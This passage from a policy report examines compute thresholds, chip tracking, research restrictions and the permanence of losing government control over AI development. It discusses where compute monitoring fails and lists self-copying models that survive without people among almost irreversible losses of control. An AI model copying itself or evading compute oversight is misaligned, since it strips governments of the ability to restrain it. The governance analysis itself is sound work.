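Regulators could lower the threshold as fast as the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls. If training efficiency triples each year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to drop to 10^24 within 4.2 years and to 10^23 within 6.3.

Even if monitoring thresholds stay the same, the number of models they cover will grow rapidly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with more added each year than the year before. Only two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, but more than 200, most of them harmless, had done so by the time *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* counted them.

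Lowering the threshold also weakens its ability to spare small developers, which Heim and Koessler count among its advantages. They estimate that the compute for a training run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million in 2024. At the same price per FLOP, a run of 10^23 FLOP would cost about $70,000, which many university departments could pay. Governments can reduce the burden by requiring less for the smallest runs covered, such as a one-page registration, and reserving tests and audits for larger runs or worrying results.

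Heim and Koessler point out that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold has to fall. If software becomes harder to attack, the same hacking ability does less damage, and regulators can lower the threshold more slowly, though this may not be true for biological weapons.

A law can set its threshold at any level, but inspectors can't detect a training run that looks like someone playing video games. Below some level, the law still applies, but inspectors learn only about the runs that people report themselves.

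### Tracking chips

Governments can also try to keep *C*_free small by tracking where AI chips are. In the timeline formula, every tenfold cut in the compute available without monitoring adds 4.9 years if the requirement falls 1.6-fold a year, 2.1 years if it falls threefold and one year if it falls tenfold.

Barnett proposes that new chips should have to confirm their location to work. He also suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing from large cloud companies instead, and restricting exports of chipmaking equipment so that production stays in a few factories. He thinks tracking new production is considerably easier than finding chips already sold.

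Some monitoring is possible now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show who used how many chips for how long. Programs that examine power use and network traffic have identified AI training with 95% accuracy when customers weren't trying to hide it. Yet the European Union, the United States and Britain have relied on developers to report their own compute, and none has an independent technical way to check the figures.

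The mechanisms that a treaty between rivals would need most are the least ready. One is a meter built into the chip that counts its operations. In one design, the extra circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such meters and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. Suppose the work started when a dangerous ability first appeared in a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed for that ability fell threefold a year, the meters would become common at about the time 10^24 FLOP was enough to produce it, or up to two years later. If it fell tenfold a year, they would be at least three years late. Developing the meters is worthwhile mainly if the work starts well before anyone has a dangerous model.

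Chip tracking also carries political risks. If only large cloud companies can buy AI chips, everyone else depends on those companies, and whoever supervises them gains a great deal of power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which argues for using compute to govern AI, warns about this centralization and proposes limiting the controls to AI chips. It also concedes that progress in hardware and software will make many such controls less effective over time. Chatham House doubts that American chip controls can by themselves stop China from developing advanced AI, and Huawei makes its own AI chips.

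Tracking AI chips does not cover gaming cards, which matter more if decentralized training improves. Kryś and colleagues also expect decentralized training runs to be harder to shut down. In principle, a government could require gaming cards to run only approved software, as many phones and game consoles already do. That would extend the rules to tens of millions of private computers, a step that Shavit rejects, as do Scher and colleagues.

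### Restricting research

A treaty could slow the fall in the requirement by limiting research into more efficient training. Such limits change *g* in the formula, so they help much more than tracking chips. Cutting the yearly gain from tenfold to threefold roughly doubles each of the times in the table, and cutting it to 1.6-fold makes them almost five times as long.

Barnett thinks any pause of more than a few months would need some restrictions of this kind, because chips are useful to inspectors only while training needs many of them. He notes that still fairly few people can advance the frontier, so governments could keep track of them and interview them regularly about their work. Rivals might also notice if many of these people disappeared into a secret program.

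A restriction on efficiency research would be hard to keep narrow. Research that makes a dangerous model cheaper to train usually does the same for a medical model, and a government can't always tell in advance which research will lower training costs. Limits on publication would restrict free speech, one of the harms Mueller warns about. Enforcement would also be difficult because efficiency research can require very little hardware, as the research behind the transformer did.

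A ban could still slow progress even if it missed some lone researchers, because it would end the large budgets companies now devote to this research. The size of the slowdown would depend on how many improvements require large experiments, which is one of the least settled questions in this field. If AI systems can do the research, interviews with human experts will reveal much less. States may also refuse to let foreign inspectors into classified programs, and a treaty partner would then have to trust that no banned research was happening there.

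### Using the warning time

A government that can't keep an ability from spreading can use the time before it spreads to prepare. Pilz and colleagues recommend requiring leading developers to tell governments about dangerous abilities as soon as they find them. Governments could then strengthen other barriers. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check each order for dangerous sequences, which helps no matter which model the customer used.

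A company with the best hacking model could also use it for defense, by finding and fixing flaws before weaker models can exploit them. It also has more chips, so it can search far more software than a small attacker can. That advantage would remain even if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the difference in model quality will shrink.

Defense has limits in other fields. A model that can predict which chemicals are poisonous may not help anyone find an antidote, even if it is better than the attacker's model. Some defenses are also intrusive. A system that protects people from manipulation by AI might have to read their private messages, and one that automatically repairs networks needs access to those networks. Pilz and colleagues add that nobody can rely on the best models for protection if those models are hard to control. They think governments may have to prevent a dangerous ability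 from spreading at all where attackers have a lasting advantage.

The time available may be short. According to Shumaker's *Anthropic's Call for a Global AI Pause*, President Trump signed an executive order establishing a preliminary 30-day government review of the most powerful models before their public release. Thirty days is long enough to test a model and repair some urgent software flaws, but not to develop a vaccine or replace old equipment in hospitals and power stations. The developer could give more warning by reporting a dangerous ability during training or keeping the model private for longer, but competitors will soon have similar models and may publish theirs.

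### Which losses are permanent

A government could try again later after some failures but not after others. Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development and rates how easily each could be undone.

| Rating | What governments could lose control of |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new training methods and heavier use of inference; the development of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of models that can survive and copy themselves without people |
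| Difficult to reverse | Existing chips that nobody can track; new chip production that nobody can track; distributed training; failed restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Broken chip monitoring; the political influence of AI companies; states' refusal to accept inspections; weak deterrence and enforcement |

Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause such harm itself, help build a model that could, or be modified to do either. The nearly permanent losses all involve knowledge or files, which are easy to copy. Even the largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies of a model on many chips. A state that deleted a dangerous model could not prove it to a rival, because verifiable deletion is an unsolved problem. The reversible losses are mostly political, and a government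 can change its policy after a frightening incident.

The losses also make each other worse. A hidden stock of chips too small to train a dangerous model today will be large enough once the computing power needed falls far enough. Barnett therefore thinks governments should start tracking chips now, even if they never decide to restrict AI. He argues that nobody will recognize the point of no return in advance, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many or can tell, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do.

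The ratings are his own judgment, and he works for MIRI, which has long favored strict limits. They measure only how hard a loss would be to undo, without considering its likelihood or harm. Cheaper training, for example, is almost irreversible but also brings large benefits. His proposals matter most to governments that want to be able to halt or steer training with high confidence. He acknowledges that comprehensive monitoring is less useful to governments that rely on company reports and legal liability, as most now do.
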